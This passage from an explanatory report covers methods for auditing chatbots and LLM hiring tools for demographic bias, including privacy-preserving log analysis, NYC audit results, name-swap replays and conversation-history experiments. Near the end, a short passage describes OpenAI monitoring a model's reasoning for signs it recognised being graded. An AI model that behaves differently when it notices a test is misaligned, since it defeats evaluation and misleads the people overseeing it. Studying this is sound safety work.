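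The narrow reading would be awkward to apply. As Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) explains in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, ChatGPT automatically determines when a question needs a web search. One conversation could therefore fall under the rule at its third message and outside it at its fourth. The narrow reading would also create a selection problem for fairness research, because researchers would receive many questions about news and products but fewer requests to improve a cover letter or talk through a personal problem.

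Other obstacles would remain under either reading. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* notes that companies need not list all the data they hold, so a researcher may not know what to request. It is also unclear whether access extends to inferred data, such as a user's probable age or sex. If a company objects to a request, the researcher and the regulator have little opportunity to verify the objection. Global Partners Digital's *Data Access for Researchers Within Digital Platforms* (2026) adds that vetting is slow and complex. Still, Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the research group AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI summaries divert readers from news sites.

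### Publishing summaries instead of conversations

A developer can also publish findings from its logs without letting anyone outside, or even its own analysts, read the conversations. Anthropic's Clio does this in five steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, while leaving out private details.
2. Clio converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that similar answers get similar numbers, and uses these to sort the conversations into clusters.
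3. It discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model reads samples from each remaining cluster and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any cluster that still reveals private information.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations, and it placed 94% in the right broad category. In a check on 5,000 real conversations, it produced no clusters with private information. The method costs about $49 for 100,000 conversations.

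The minimum cluster size is the main difficulty for fairness work. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of Clio's privacy, gives a cluster of fewer than 50 conversations as an example of one that Clio would remove. Suppose a cluster contains 400 conversations about drug doses, 12 of them from members of a small minority. The chatbot gives poor answers to all 12, and to 5% of everyone else. The overall rate of poor answers is about 8%, which doesn't show who received them. If the analyst splits the cluster by group, the 12 conversations fall below the threshold and are removed, so the results describe only the majority.

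The threshold also hides rare harms. A harm that occurs once in 10,000 conversations will appear about ten times in a sample of 100,000. A sample of a million would contain about 100 cases, but they could pass the threshold only if Clio put them in the same cluster, and splitting them by group could push them below it again. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour. Clio also doesn't support analysis by geography. The researchers compared languages and found, for example, that conversations in Japanese were more likely to discuss elder care. That is a difference in what people asked about, and it doesn't show whether Japanese speakers got worse answers.

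Anthropic relaxes these limits when it uses Clio to look for misuse. It drops the size thresholds and allows a small number of authorised staff to trace the results to individual accounts. The company could therefore probably study small groups under similar controls if it had the group labels and a legal basis for using them.

### Adding noise

Clio's privacy depends on models following their instructions, and *CLIOPATRA* shows how to extract private information from summaries of this kind. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. Take a log x and another log x′ that differs only by the addition or removal of one conversation. A method M is differentially private if, for every set E of possible results,

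Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

When ε and δ are small, the published results are almost equally likely with or without any one conversation, so they reveal little about that conversation. The method does this by adding random noise, with the amount based on how much one conversation could change the results.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google, presents a differentially private version of Clio. The system adds noise when it chooses cluster centres and when it counts the conversations in each cluster, then skips any cluster whose noisy count is too low. A model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the summaries receives only the top keywords. The researchers ran the system on a public collection of conversations and measured how many of the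 topics found by a simplified Clio also appeared in the private summaries.

| Privacy setting | ε for clusters | ε for keywords | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | – | – | 91% |
| Very low | 10 | 5 | 72% |
| Low | 8 | 4 | 46% |
| Medium | 4 | 2 | 27% |
| High | 2 | 1 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the very low privacy setting to 300 at the high one. Between the two weakest settings, it fell by only 11% while topic coverage fell by 36%, so Liu and colleagues suspect that the method systematically excludes some kinds of conversation, though they couldn't tell which. A reader might not notice the loss, because a model that compared the two sets of summaries preferred the private ones 62% to 70% of the time. Even the high setting is not very strict. Its total ε of 5, which includes the noise used to build the keyword list, allows the probability of a result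 to change by a factor of about 148.

An operator that publishes a few counts chosen in advance would lose much less accuracy. Suppose the majority had 5,000 conversations with 500 poor answers, and the minority had 40 with 8. With ε = 1, the noise needed to hide one conversation has a standard deviation of about 1.4 answers. That shifts the majority's rate of 10% by about 0.03 percentage points and the minority's rate of 20% by about 3.5. The minority's rate already has a sampling error of 6 points, which is larger than the shift from the noise.

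Liu and colleagues' privacy guarantee covers only single conversations, and most people have more than one. Hiding everything about a user with up to ten conversations takes ten times as much noise. That noise shifts the majority's rate by 0.3 percentage points and the minority's by about 35, which is too much for a useful comparison.

### Conversations that users donate

Users can also donate their own records, which gives researchers full conversations without the developer's cooperation. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study, a script on each donor's computer removed names, email addresses and other contact details before upload. Another team they cite obtained ChatGPT histories through people's GDPR right to a copy of their data. With explicit consent, a study could also ask donors about their race, but donors still differ from other users in the ways described earlier.

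A script that removes names on the donor's computer protects privacy but can also delete a demographic cue. If ChatGPT had stored the name of a user called Lakisha, a researcher working from the cleaned file might not know that the model had received the name. The script could replace each name with a label for the group it suggests, but that label might be special-category data. A script that looks for names and addresses will also miss other details that may identify someone, such as a description of their job in a small town.

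### What limits outside audits

A controlled audit needs no private records, but it does need access to the model, which the developer controls. OpenAI's terms of use have forbidden users from extracting ChatGPT's output automatically, which makes it hard to send thousands of matched requests through the consumer product. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers who planned to use fictitious profiles to test job sites for discrimination challenged the main American computer-crime law. A federal court held that breaking a website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under that law. A company can still close an auditor's accounts or sue for breach of contract. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), Article 40(12) is meant to remove barriers to research, especially those that platforms create, but it is uncertain whether answers given to an auditor's test account count as publicly accessible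 data.

Most auditors use an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests directly to the model. Developers generally allow automated use of an API, and auditors can often choose a dated version of the model. But the consumer product may add hidden instructions, web search and memories of earlier conversations, any of which could change how the model responds to a name. Eloundou and colleagues partly addressed this by publishing how OpenAI's models receive Custom Instructions, the profile a user can write for ChatGPT. Outsiders can now present a name to the model in the same form, although the format may have changed since 2024. Even the same model can behave differently in another setup, as the two copies of gemma3 did in the pain-management audit.

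Developers can also change the model behind a consumer product without telling anyone. If an auditor sent all of Emily's requests one week and all of Greg's the next, an update that improved answers by 3 points would look like a cue effect of 3 points in Greg's favour. Sending both sets in random order over the same period prevents this. The auditor can also repeat a fixed set of prompts every day and look for changes larger than the noise floor. If the answers shift during the audit, the auditor should report the results from before and after the shift separately, since they may come from different models.

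## What records of real use have shown about language models

Most published research on chatbot logs describes what people use chatbots for. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used donated ChatGPT histories to examine the purpose and topic of each conversation and how the user engaged with the model. They found that personal matters made up 55% to 64% of conversations across the four countries, and that translation between Urdu and English was a distinctive use in Pakistan. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) examines the Australian conversations in WildChat and treats its comparisons with other countries as descriptive. These findings show unequal use, but detecting unequal treatment also requires a measure of how well the chatbot served each person, which such research seldom includes.

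### Refusals and answer quality

Refusals are among the easiest failures to count. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), researchers sampled 1,000 turns that drew positive feedback, 1,000 that drew negative feedback and 1,000 random turns from each of two chat collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. The models refused about 2.5% of the time in LMSYS-Chat-1M and less than 1% in WildChat. The rates were similar whether users had reacted well or badly, so refusals don't seem to explain much of people's dissatisfaction. The researchers did not compare groups of users.

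At a refusal rate of 1%, a sample of 1,000 conversations contains about ten refusals, too few to compare groups reliably. An analyst would need about 7,700 conversations from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between refusal rates of 1% and 1.5%.

*RAW* (2026), a study of refusals, notes that the public version of WildChat also leaves out content that a moderation filter flagged, and that most of the variation between refusing and complying occurs in this content. The researchers had to use a restricted version that keeps it. If the filter flags one group's way of writing more often than another's, the public version will also lose more of that group's refusals. The users recorded in LMSYS-Chat-1M could adjust how randomly the model chose its words, but the dataset does not include their settings, so two groups could get different answers because they had chosen different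 settings.

Other researchers have rated the quality of answers in logs. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) used checklists to score answers to 14,727 WildChat questions about security and privacy. The researchers kept only English prompts because differences in language and culture would have confounded their results. That was sensible for their purpose, but it ruled out comparing users by language, one of the few group comparisons WildChat allows, since the collection doesn't record users' age, sex or race.

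Languages are easier to compare with a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. On *HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark, GPT-4o refused none of 400 questions in English, six in Swahili and eight in Zulu. The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of questions across nine languages, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. These results suggest that GPT-4o may have refused Zulu speakers slightly more often than English speakers, but they don't show the rate in real use, because people who write to a chatbot in Zulu may ask quite different questions.

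### How common a problem is

A log can show how often a problem occurs in real use, which a controlled audit can't do alone. The analyst grades a random sample of responses and reports the share with the problem. This share, called the prevalence, is a weighted average like those in the decomposition of the observed gap, so it depends on what people ask as well as how the model behaves.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) shows how much the measured rate of bias can depend on the mix of questions. The company wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, emotionally charged liberal and emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 then graded the answers from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias, such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own or covering only one side. The models showed little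 or no bias on the neutral and mild prompts and moderate bias on the charged ones. But when OpenAI applied the same method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic, it estimated that less than 0.01% of responses showed any sign of political bias.

Both results can be true of the same model. Two fifths of the test prompts were charged, whereas OpenAI attributes the low rate in real use partly to how rarely people ask politically slanted questions. The invented figures below show the effect.

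| Kind of prompt | Share of the test | Share of real traffic | Responses that show bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charged political | 40% | 0.05% | 10% |
| Other political | 60% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Everything else | 0% | 98.95% | 0% |
| Overall rate of bias | about 4% in the test | 0.006% in real traffic | |

The model behaves identically in both columns, but the test rate is nearly 700 times the real one because most real requests are for things like recipes and computer code. If the analyst counted only political responses, the real rate would be about 0.6%. A user who asks only charged questions would get a biased response one time in ten. Even an overall rate of 0.01% would mean 100,000 biased responses in a billion.

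The production estimate is difficult to check because OpenAI's post does not give the sample size or the score at which a response counted as biased. Even if no sampled responses were biased, an analyst would need about 30,000 of them to put the rate below 0.01% with 95% confidence. False alarms from the grader are less of a concern, because wrongly flagging even one response in 1,000 would have pushed the estimate above 0.01%. Missed cases are harder to rule out because they would lower the estimate.

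OpenAI estimated political slant and did not compare demographic groups. It found that charged liberal prompts drew more biased answers than charged conservative ones, but the two sides' prompts asked different questions, so the wording could account for some of the difference. A low overall rate can also coexist with a much higher rate for one group. If 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers were biased, and all of those went to a group that receives 1% of its answers, then 1% of the answers that group received would be biased.

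### Research papers scored without their authors' names

Researchers can also have a model judge records of real work. In *Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) analysed ChatGPT's scores for 89,744 journal articles that British universities had submitted to the 2021 Research Excellence Framework (REF), a national assessment of research quality. Each prompt contained only the article's title and abstract, along with instructions, based on the official criteria, to score it from 1 to 4. The study is observational because nobody altered the articles, but it does not use a deployment log, since researchers requested the scores and the official assessors had not used them.

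The researchers inferred each first author's gender from their first name and kept only names that belong to one gender at least 95% of the time. That left 35,062 articles with a female first author and 54,682 with a male one. In most of the 34 fields, articles with male first authors scored slightly higher, especially in health, science and engineering.

ChatGPT did not receive the authors' names, so they can't have influenced its scores, but the kind of research may have. Earlier studies found that ChatGPT scores theory, statistics and experiments higher than surveys, and that women in some fields use qualitative methods more often than men. Kousha and Thelwall also checked whether men wrote more complex abstracts, which ChatGPT tends to favour, but this did not explain the pattern.

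Judging whether the gap is unfair requires knowing how good each article was. The REF destroyed its scores for individual articles, so the researchers gave each article the average score of its department. They ranked the articles in each field by this average and by ChatGPT's score, and compared the two ranks. Articles with male first authors did better under ChatGPT's ranking in 23 of the 34 fields. The difference was statistically significant in 13 fields, and favoured men in 11 of those 13. Chance alone would produce about two significant differences.

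However, the departmental average can create such a difference by itself. If a department has two articles, one by a man that experts scored 4 and one by a woman that they scored 2, the average is 3 for both. Even if ChatGPT gives the same scores as the experts, comparing its scores with the average makes it appear to have raised the man's score and lowered the woman's. A previous study provides some evidence that this matters. With the real scores, replacing expert judgement with citation counts slightly helped women, but with the departmental averages, citations appeared to favour men in most fields.

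Team authorship also makes the result harder to interpret, since the first author is only one contributor. Among single-author articles, the researchers found no clear pattern in the social sciences. In the arts and humanities, the differences favoured women in nine of ten fields, but none of those differences was significant.

Even the destroyed scores would not have settled whether ChatGPT was fair. The departmental averages also favoured men in most fields, and experts may undervalue the same kinds of research as ChatGPT does. Swapping names would test only whether the names themselves affect the scores. In one such experiment that Kousha and Thelwall describe, Vasu and colleagues changed the authors' details on 252 conference papers and found small effects. Gemini and Llama tended to favour male names, while GPT-4o mini and Mistral tended to favour female ones. A university could prevent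 that kind of bias by removing the names, but the gap in the REF articles appeared even though the names had been removed.

### Impact ratios in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which makes employers publish group comparisons for their automated hiring tools, covers tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) defines the measure that auditors must report:

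impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most-selected group

If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.8. Under the federal four-fifths rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a selection method harms a group. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

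For tools that produce scores, auditors replace the selection rate with the share of each group scoring above the median. This can hide a gap among the highest scorers. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply and half of each group score above the median, but 15% of men and 5% of women reach the top tenth. The published ratio of the two groups' shares is 1, but an employer who interviews the top tenth invites three men for every woman.

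An impact ratio expresses the observed gap as a fraction and has the same weakness. If a good answer counts as a selection, the first of the two invented chatbots described earlier has a ratio of 66/84, or 0.79, and narrowly fails the four-fifths rule, even though it served men and women identically on each topic. The second chatbot penalised women on every request but passes. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) points out that companies can calculate the ratio without knowing which applicants were qualified. This makes the ratio practical, but it also means that equal ratios do not show that a tool judged people accurately.

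*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is the best overview of the published results, covering 44 reports that contain 116 audits. The rules for these audits call for historical data from the tool's actual use, which auditors may pool across employers, and allow test data only when there are too few real records. Three quarters of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data. In at least one case, the test scores came from a random-number function, so they had nothing to do with the tool.

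In 53% of the audits, at least one group had a ratio below 0.8, always in a comparison by race or by race and sex together. *Null Compliance* (2024), an earlier study of 13 reports, found that 96% of ratios were above 0.8. The samples differ, but the figures are compatible because the first counts audits and the second counts ratios. If each ratio has a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, an audit with 20 independent ratios has a 56% chance of containing at least one that does.

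Missing data make these ratios uncertain. Auditors are not allowed to infer an applicant's race or sex, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains, so anyone who doesn't state it is left out of the calculation. This happened to some applicants in 83% of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the missing applicants belonged to the group in question, an assumption they acknowledge is extreme. When they instead spread the missing applicants across groups in proportion to the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

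Few employers have published audits. *Null Compliance* found audits for 5% of the employers it sampled and the required notices to applicants for 3%. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so a missing audit does not prove a violation. Enforcement was weak in the first two years. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but state auditors reviewing the same material found at least 17 potential problems. The city agency has since become more aggressive, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decisions among the agency's early priorities.

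### Audited hiring tools that use language models

The rules don't require employers to publish what kind of model a tool uses. FairNow's *Bias Audit for Ashby’s Criteria Evaluation Model* (2024), for example, refers only to "an algorithm" that reads résumés. At least two audited tools use language models. Gem's AI Ranking scores résumés, and Eightfold's AI Interviewer questions applicants aloud and scores the transcripts. The figures for Gem come from BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2024). Those for Eightfold come from BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2026), except the count of applicants of unknown gender, which is in Eightfold's *AI Interviewer, audited for bias. Published in full* (2026).

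| Tool and comparison | Data | Scoring rates | Impact ratio | Applicants left out as unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gem, women and men | Real applicants | 46.5% and 50.2% | 0.927 | 4,097 |
| Gem, Black applicants and those of two or more races | Real applicants | 43.3% and 50.0% | 0.867 | 4,565 |
| Eightfold, women and men | Real interviews | 74.7% and 75.4% | 0.990 | 1,235 |
| Eightfold, White and Black candidates | Synthetic interviews | 65.5% and 67.6% | 0.969 | – |

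BABL AI passed both tools, although the companies ran the tests themselves and BABL AI checked their work. Gem's ratios are all above 0.8, but its gender gap of 3.7 points is too large to explain by chance. With 7,903 men and 3,946 women, the 95% interval for the gap is about 1.8 to 5.6 points, if the applicants are independent. The audit can't show whether the model responded to signs of gender or the men's résumés fitted the criteria better.

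Gem's result for Black applicants also depends on the choice of comparison group. Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander applicants had the highest scoring rate, 57.1%, but there were only 21 of them, and the rules let auditors exclude groups that make up less than 2% of the data. If BABL AI had compared Black applicants with those 21 people, the ratio would have been 0.76, below the four-fifths threshold. Excluding such a small group is reasonable, but the example shows that a few applicants can determine whether a tool appears to pass.

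Even "historical" data may include scores that could not have affected whether a real applicant got an interview, because the tool scored the application later. Ashby launched its tool in July 2024 and added to its data by running the tool on applications from earlier that year. Gem's data go back to December 2018, probably before such a product existed, so some of its scores were probably also added later.

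Eightfold had too few real records to compare races, so it had a language model play the candidates, using 12 personas such as "competent" and "anxious". Only the candidate's name indicated race. Such an audit normally relies on real use, but this part was therefore much closer to a correspondence audit. The seven racial groups' ratios ranged from 0.963 to 1, which is some evidence that names made little difference in these interviews. The result provides almost no evidence about real applicants from those groups, because Eightfold did not try to reproduce their speech or work histories in the personas.

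## Replaying real conversations with the user's identity changed

A replay design takes real prompts or conversations and reruns them with the user's apparent identity changed. The requests come from a log, so they reflect what people really ask, and the researcher controls the identity cue, as in an audit. The main example is OpenAI's study of first-person fairness in ChatGPT, in which Eloundou and colleagues started with 1.1 million real prompts. ChatGPT can remember a user's name between conversations, so the researchers stored different names in this memory and generated an answer for each, without changing the prompt. A second model, GPT-4o, compared the answers and reported only overall patterns, so the researchers didn't have to read private chats. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), the study covered two genders, four racial and ethnic groups, six language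 models, and 66 tasks such as "write a story".

### How the net score removes chance differences

A chatbot's answers vary from run to run, and some of the variation will look like stereotyping. Suppose users ask for a story about someone's first day at work, and half of the stories are about a nurse and half about an engineer, whatever the user's name. If each story written for a woman is paired with one written for a man, then in about a quarter of the pairs the woman will get the nurse and the man the engineer by chance. A judge who knew which story went to whom might call each of those pairs a harmful stereotype.

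The researchers dealt with this by having GPT-4o judge each pair in both directions. The forward rate is how often it finds a harmful stereotype when the answers carry the correct group labels. The reverse rate is how often it finds one when the labels are swapped, as if the man had received the woman's answer. Then

net stereotype score = forward rate − reverse rate

If the name has no effect, the two answers are draws from the same distribution, so swapping their labels makes no difference on average and the score is zero. In the story example, both rates are 25%.

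Let p be the probability of a nurse story under a woman's name and q the probability under a man's. The forward rate is p(1 − q), the reverse rate is q(1 − p), and the difference is p − q. With p at 55% and q at 45%, the rates are 30.25% and 20.25%, so the score is 10 points, which is the true effect of the name. The flip rate, which adds the two rates, would be only one point above the noise floor.

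Because the score is an average, stereotyping on some prompts can cancel out the opposite effect on others. Reporting the score separately for each task, as OpenAI did, reduces this problem, but effects can still cancel out within a task.

### What OpenAI found

Eloundou and colleagues found no significant difference in the quality of answers between names associated with different genders, races or ethnicities. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in under 0.1% of pairs overall. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, had the highest rate, at above 2% on story writing. Every newer model had a rate below 1% on every task. Longer, open-ended answers were more likely to contain a stereotype, probably because they leave the model more to decide.

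The study also compared models before and after reinforcement learning, a stage of post-training that rewards a model for the answers its developers prefer. The stereotype differences were 3 to 12 times larger before this stage. This is good evidence that post-training can reduce a model's response to names. It doesn't show the same for dialect, where training on human feedback had not detectably improved GPT-3.5.

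The study needed so many prompts because these rates are so low. If the judge flags 1.0% of pairs in the forward direction and 0.9% in reverse, the net score is 0.1%, and a study would need about 150,000 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting it. An audit with a few thousand invented prompts would almost certainly report that the name had no effect.

The results depend heavily on GPT-4o's judgement of what is harmful. For example, users with female-sounding names got more stories with female protagonists, and OpenAI notes that some people might welcome this and others might not. When the researchers compared GPT-4o's ratings of public chats with those of human raters, the two agreed more than 90% of the time on gender but less often on race and ethnicity. The 90% figure is reassuring only if the sample contained a fair number of harmful pairs, because a judge that rated everything harmless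 would agree with people on nearly all ordinary chats. GPT-4o also found fewer harmful stereotypes about race than about gender. Because its ratings matched people's less often on race, it is hard to know whether the models treated races more equally or GPT-4o missed more of the problems.

The study replayed only the first message of each conversation. Later messages are harder to replay because they respond to earlier answers. If a user wrote "make the second paragraph shorter" and the new answer has only one paragraph, the recorded message no longer makes sense. The results therefore leave out any harm that develops over a longer exchange. They also leave out group differences in style and topic, as the results of any name swap do. Because the prompts are private, outsiders can't rerun them with a different judge.

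### From a replay to a fixed test

OpenAI has since turned the method into a standard test, which it reports in system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. The version in the April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 uses a fixed set of more than 600 prompts instead of replaying a sample of the log. The prompts were chosen because they often produced biased answers from GPT-4o-mini. In each conversation, the user first gives a name, such as Brian or Ashley, the model greets the user by that name, and the user then makes the request. GPT-4o still judges the responses, and the test compares only male and female names.

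OpenAI says these prompts are about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, so it divides each model's result by ten to estimate the difference in everyday use. The estimates were 0.0128 for GPT-5.1, 0.0100 for GPT-5.2, 0.0088 for GPT-5.4 and 0.0112 for GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 estimate is within the confidence intervals for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so there is no clear trend.

A score of 0.0112 is not comparable to the overall rate from 2024. Taken literally, it means that the name makes a biased answer about 1.1 percentage points more likely, which is more than ten times the 2024 rate. But the name now comes up in the conversation itself, the models are different, and nobody can tell from the test whether ten is the right divisor. The right divisor probably also differs between models. A set of prompts selected for one old model's failures may be ten times as hard as normal for that model but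 only three times as hard for its successors, which may have new failures that the set doesn't contain. The test is useful for comparing models on the same prompts, but an estimate for real use needs a fresh sample of real requests. The later card for GPT-5.6 describes the same test with the same divisor.

That card also contains some evidence for another advantage of real prompts, which is that models may be less likely to recognise them as a test. OpenAI used a monitoring model to check GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning for signs that it was thinking about how it would be graded. These signs were very rare when the test simulated ordinary ChatGPT traffic and much more common in some artificial tests, especially those that set impossible coding tasks. A model can recognise a test without writing that down, so this doesn't prove that replayed prompts pass as real ones, but it does make them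 a sensible choice for an auditor who worries that a model behaves differently when it notices a test.

### Real histories before fixed questions

*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) reversed OpenAI's design by keeping the request the same and changing the conversation before it. The conversations came from PRISM, a collection of 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and 21 language models that includes each person's age, gender, ethnicity and other details. The researchers placed each conversation before a fixed question, as if the same person had gone on to ask it, and gave both to Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B. The questions covered medical advice, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries. The answers should not have depended on who was asking. A salary question, for instance, stated the job, the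 location and the applicant's qualifications.

The researchers then compared the answers that followed different groups' conversations, using a statistical model for each question that accounted for repeated conversations by the same person, the chatbot used, and the type of conversation. In some of the five areas, answers to more than half of the questions differed significantly between Black and White users or between women and men.

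Some of the differences consistently favored one group. Both models recommended lower salaries after conversations with non-White users than after those with White users, and Llama 3 recommended higher salaries to women than to men. The largest average salary difference was just over $400. Both models were also less likely to tell women and non-binary people that they qualified for benefits. Older people were less likely to be told to see a doctor than younger people with the same symptoms.

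The counts of affected questions exaggerate how common such questions would be in practice. For medicine and law, Kearney and colleagues kept the questions that each model was most uncertain about, whose answers are the easiest to change. They also tested each question at the 5% level, so about one question in 20 would appear affected by chance. The confidence intervals for the results on consistent direction are probably too narrow, because the researchers placed every conversation before every question but their final statistical model had no term for the individual conversation or user.

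Because the question was the same, any difference between two answers must come from the conversation history. The histories differed in subject, style, the earlier chatbot's replies and sometimes a stated identity, so a gap between groups doesn't show that the model identified a user's group and responded to it.

### Small gaps between groups, large gaps between conversations

In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) investigated what in the histories was responsible. They reused PRISM and 50 of Kearney's questions from each area, and added 26,521 English conversations by 1,220 people in India and the United States. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B. They averaged each person's results before comparing groups, which avoids treating one person's many answers as independent evidence.

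The gaps between groups were small. Where groups differed significantly on salary, the two groups furthest apart differed by $360 on average and $571 at most. In the other four areas, the average significant gap was between 0.75 and 2.52 percentage points, and the largest was 4.92 points, or about 2.5 questions out of 50. These figures are probably somewhat high, because they come from the most distant pair of groups and only from comparisons that reached significance. Individual conversation histories mattered far more, and changing from one to another could move the recommended salary by up to $20,000.

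The models didn't seem to be inferring who the user was. The researchers asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, to infer seven personal characteristics from each PRISM conversation. It did better than always guessing the largest group on only two of them, gender and English proficiency. For ethnicity, it scored 68, while always guessing the largest group scored 73.

The conversation's topic predicted the answers much better. The models recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about tight budgets or looking for work. In the larger collection, features of the conversation, most importantly its topic, accounted for 78% of the variation in Llama's salary recommendations. Most people in that collection received an assigned opening prompt instead of choosing their own subject, so the pattern is unlikely to come from differences between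 people who prefer different topics.

Neplenbroek and colleagues also compared pairs of PRISM users directly. The table shows the average difference between the salaries Gemma recommended to the two users in each pair.

| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic added about $180 to the difference, while changing the group added $3 to $14. This comparison slightly understates the effect of group because it ignores the direction of each difference. Large variation between individuals therefore mostly obscures a consistent gap between groups, much as a flip rate obscures a name's effect. If the differences follow a bell curve, even a steady $360 gap would raise an average of $1,494 by less than $30. The same limitation applies to topic, but topic still made a clear difference.

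Topic can produce gaps between groups because groups talk about different things. Younger PRISM users discussed job searches more often, and they received slightly lower salary recommendations. Kearney's team tested different models and found lower recommendations for older users, so the direction isn't settled. Women and non-binary people talked more about gender and LGBTQ+ identity, which led to more liberal answers on political questions. But topic explains only part of the group differences. When the researchers added it to a statistical model that already included many features of the language, the influence of personal characteristics fell by about 14%. Some of those features already captured topic, so its full contribution may be larger.

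These results show that both main methods can miss unfair treatment that depends on earlier conversations. Name-swap audits use empty or identical conversations, so they won't detect that a model gives worse advice to anyone who has recently mentioned a tight budget. An analyst with a log can see the resulting difference in advice but could easily explain it away by controlling for the topic of earlier conversations. Controlling for the current question is reasonable, because a nurse and an engineer should get different salary advice. But an earlier chat about a cheap holiday doesn't justify a lower figure for the same job, so controlling for it removes part of the unfairness from the comparison.

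A difference of up to $20,000 between conversations is also a problem even if every group has the same average, because two equally qualified people would go into a negotiation with very different advice due to something irrelevant they had said earlier. Telling the model to ignore the user's characteristics reduced the differences only on political questions.

Both studies add questions to conversations whose users never asked them. A real user who had been planning a holiday might start a new chat before asking about salary, and might word the question in a personal way. PRISM's participants were also paid to talk to chatbots, often about their values or something controversial. The size of the effect in ordinary use is therefore still unknown. Operators are in the best position to measure it because their logs contain real salary questions and the history that preceded them.

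### Do artificial tests predict real behaviour?

A few researchers have compared artificial and real inputs, with mixed results. Elbouanani and colleagues measured how much a model's classification of a sentence changes when only the name of a politician, party, company or news source changes. They first used real text from four collections, including news articles, tweets and fact-checked statements. They replaced the original name with a blank, had GPT-5.1 remove details that would reveal the name, and inserted each of the other names. They then repeated the process with sentences that GPT-5.1 had written from scratch, and checked whether the same names led to more or less favorable classifications.

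The two sets of scores agreed strongly. For the basic version of Llama 3 70B, their correlation ranged from 0.88 to 0.98, depending on the collection and language. For the version trained to follow instructions, which is closer to what people use, it ranged from 0.74 to 0.95. Artificial sentences therefore seem adequate for identifying which companies or politicians a model favours.

The result supports audits of users' names only weakly. A correlation shows that two tests rank names similarly, but it would be just as high if every effect were twice as large in real text. The names in this study also have strong and very different reputations. Emily and Lakisha differ much less in a model's training data than Google and a company known for a nuclear accident, so noise could easily hide any agreement between the two tests in an audit of users' names. GPT-5.1 had also edited the real sentences,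 which may have made them more like the artificial ones.

For chatbots with memory, by contrast, answers collected through an API can differ from those users get in their own accounts. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users, who pasted 13 prompts into their own accounts. The researchers also sent the same prompts repeatedly through an API, with no information about the user. When the prompt asked for five companies, the API answers included Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%, compared with 35% and 37% in real accounts. Answers from real accounts were more varied on all nine questions that asked for recommendations.

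The researchers also tried to imitate real accounts by adding information about an invented user. Adding a WildChat conversation, either a random one or the most relevant one, produced less variety than the real accounts had. A written profile of the user tended to produce more than either kind of conversation. On 23% of 514 exam questions, ten simulated users with WildChat histories got at least one answer from GPT-4o mini that had not appeared in ten ordinary runs. The noise floor measured through an API can thus be much lower than the variation between real accounts.

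More varied answers aren't necessarily unfair. Wang and colleagues recruited equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men, but did not report gaps between the groups. With 200 Black and 200 White users of each product, they could reliably have detected only gaps of about 13 percentage points or more in how often the product recommended Tesla. Some of the difference between accounts and the API may come from the products' hidden instructions or web search rather than the information they had about the user.

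### A practical sequence

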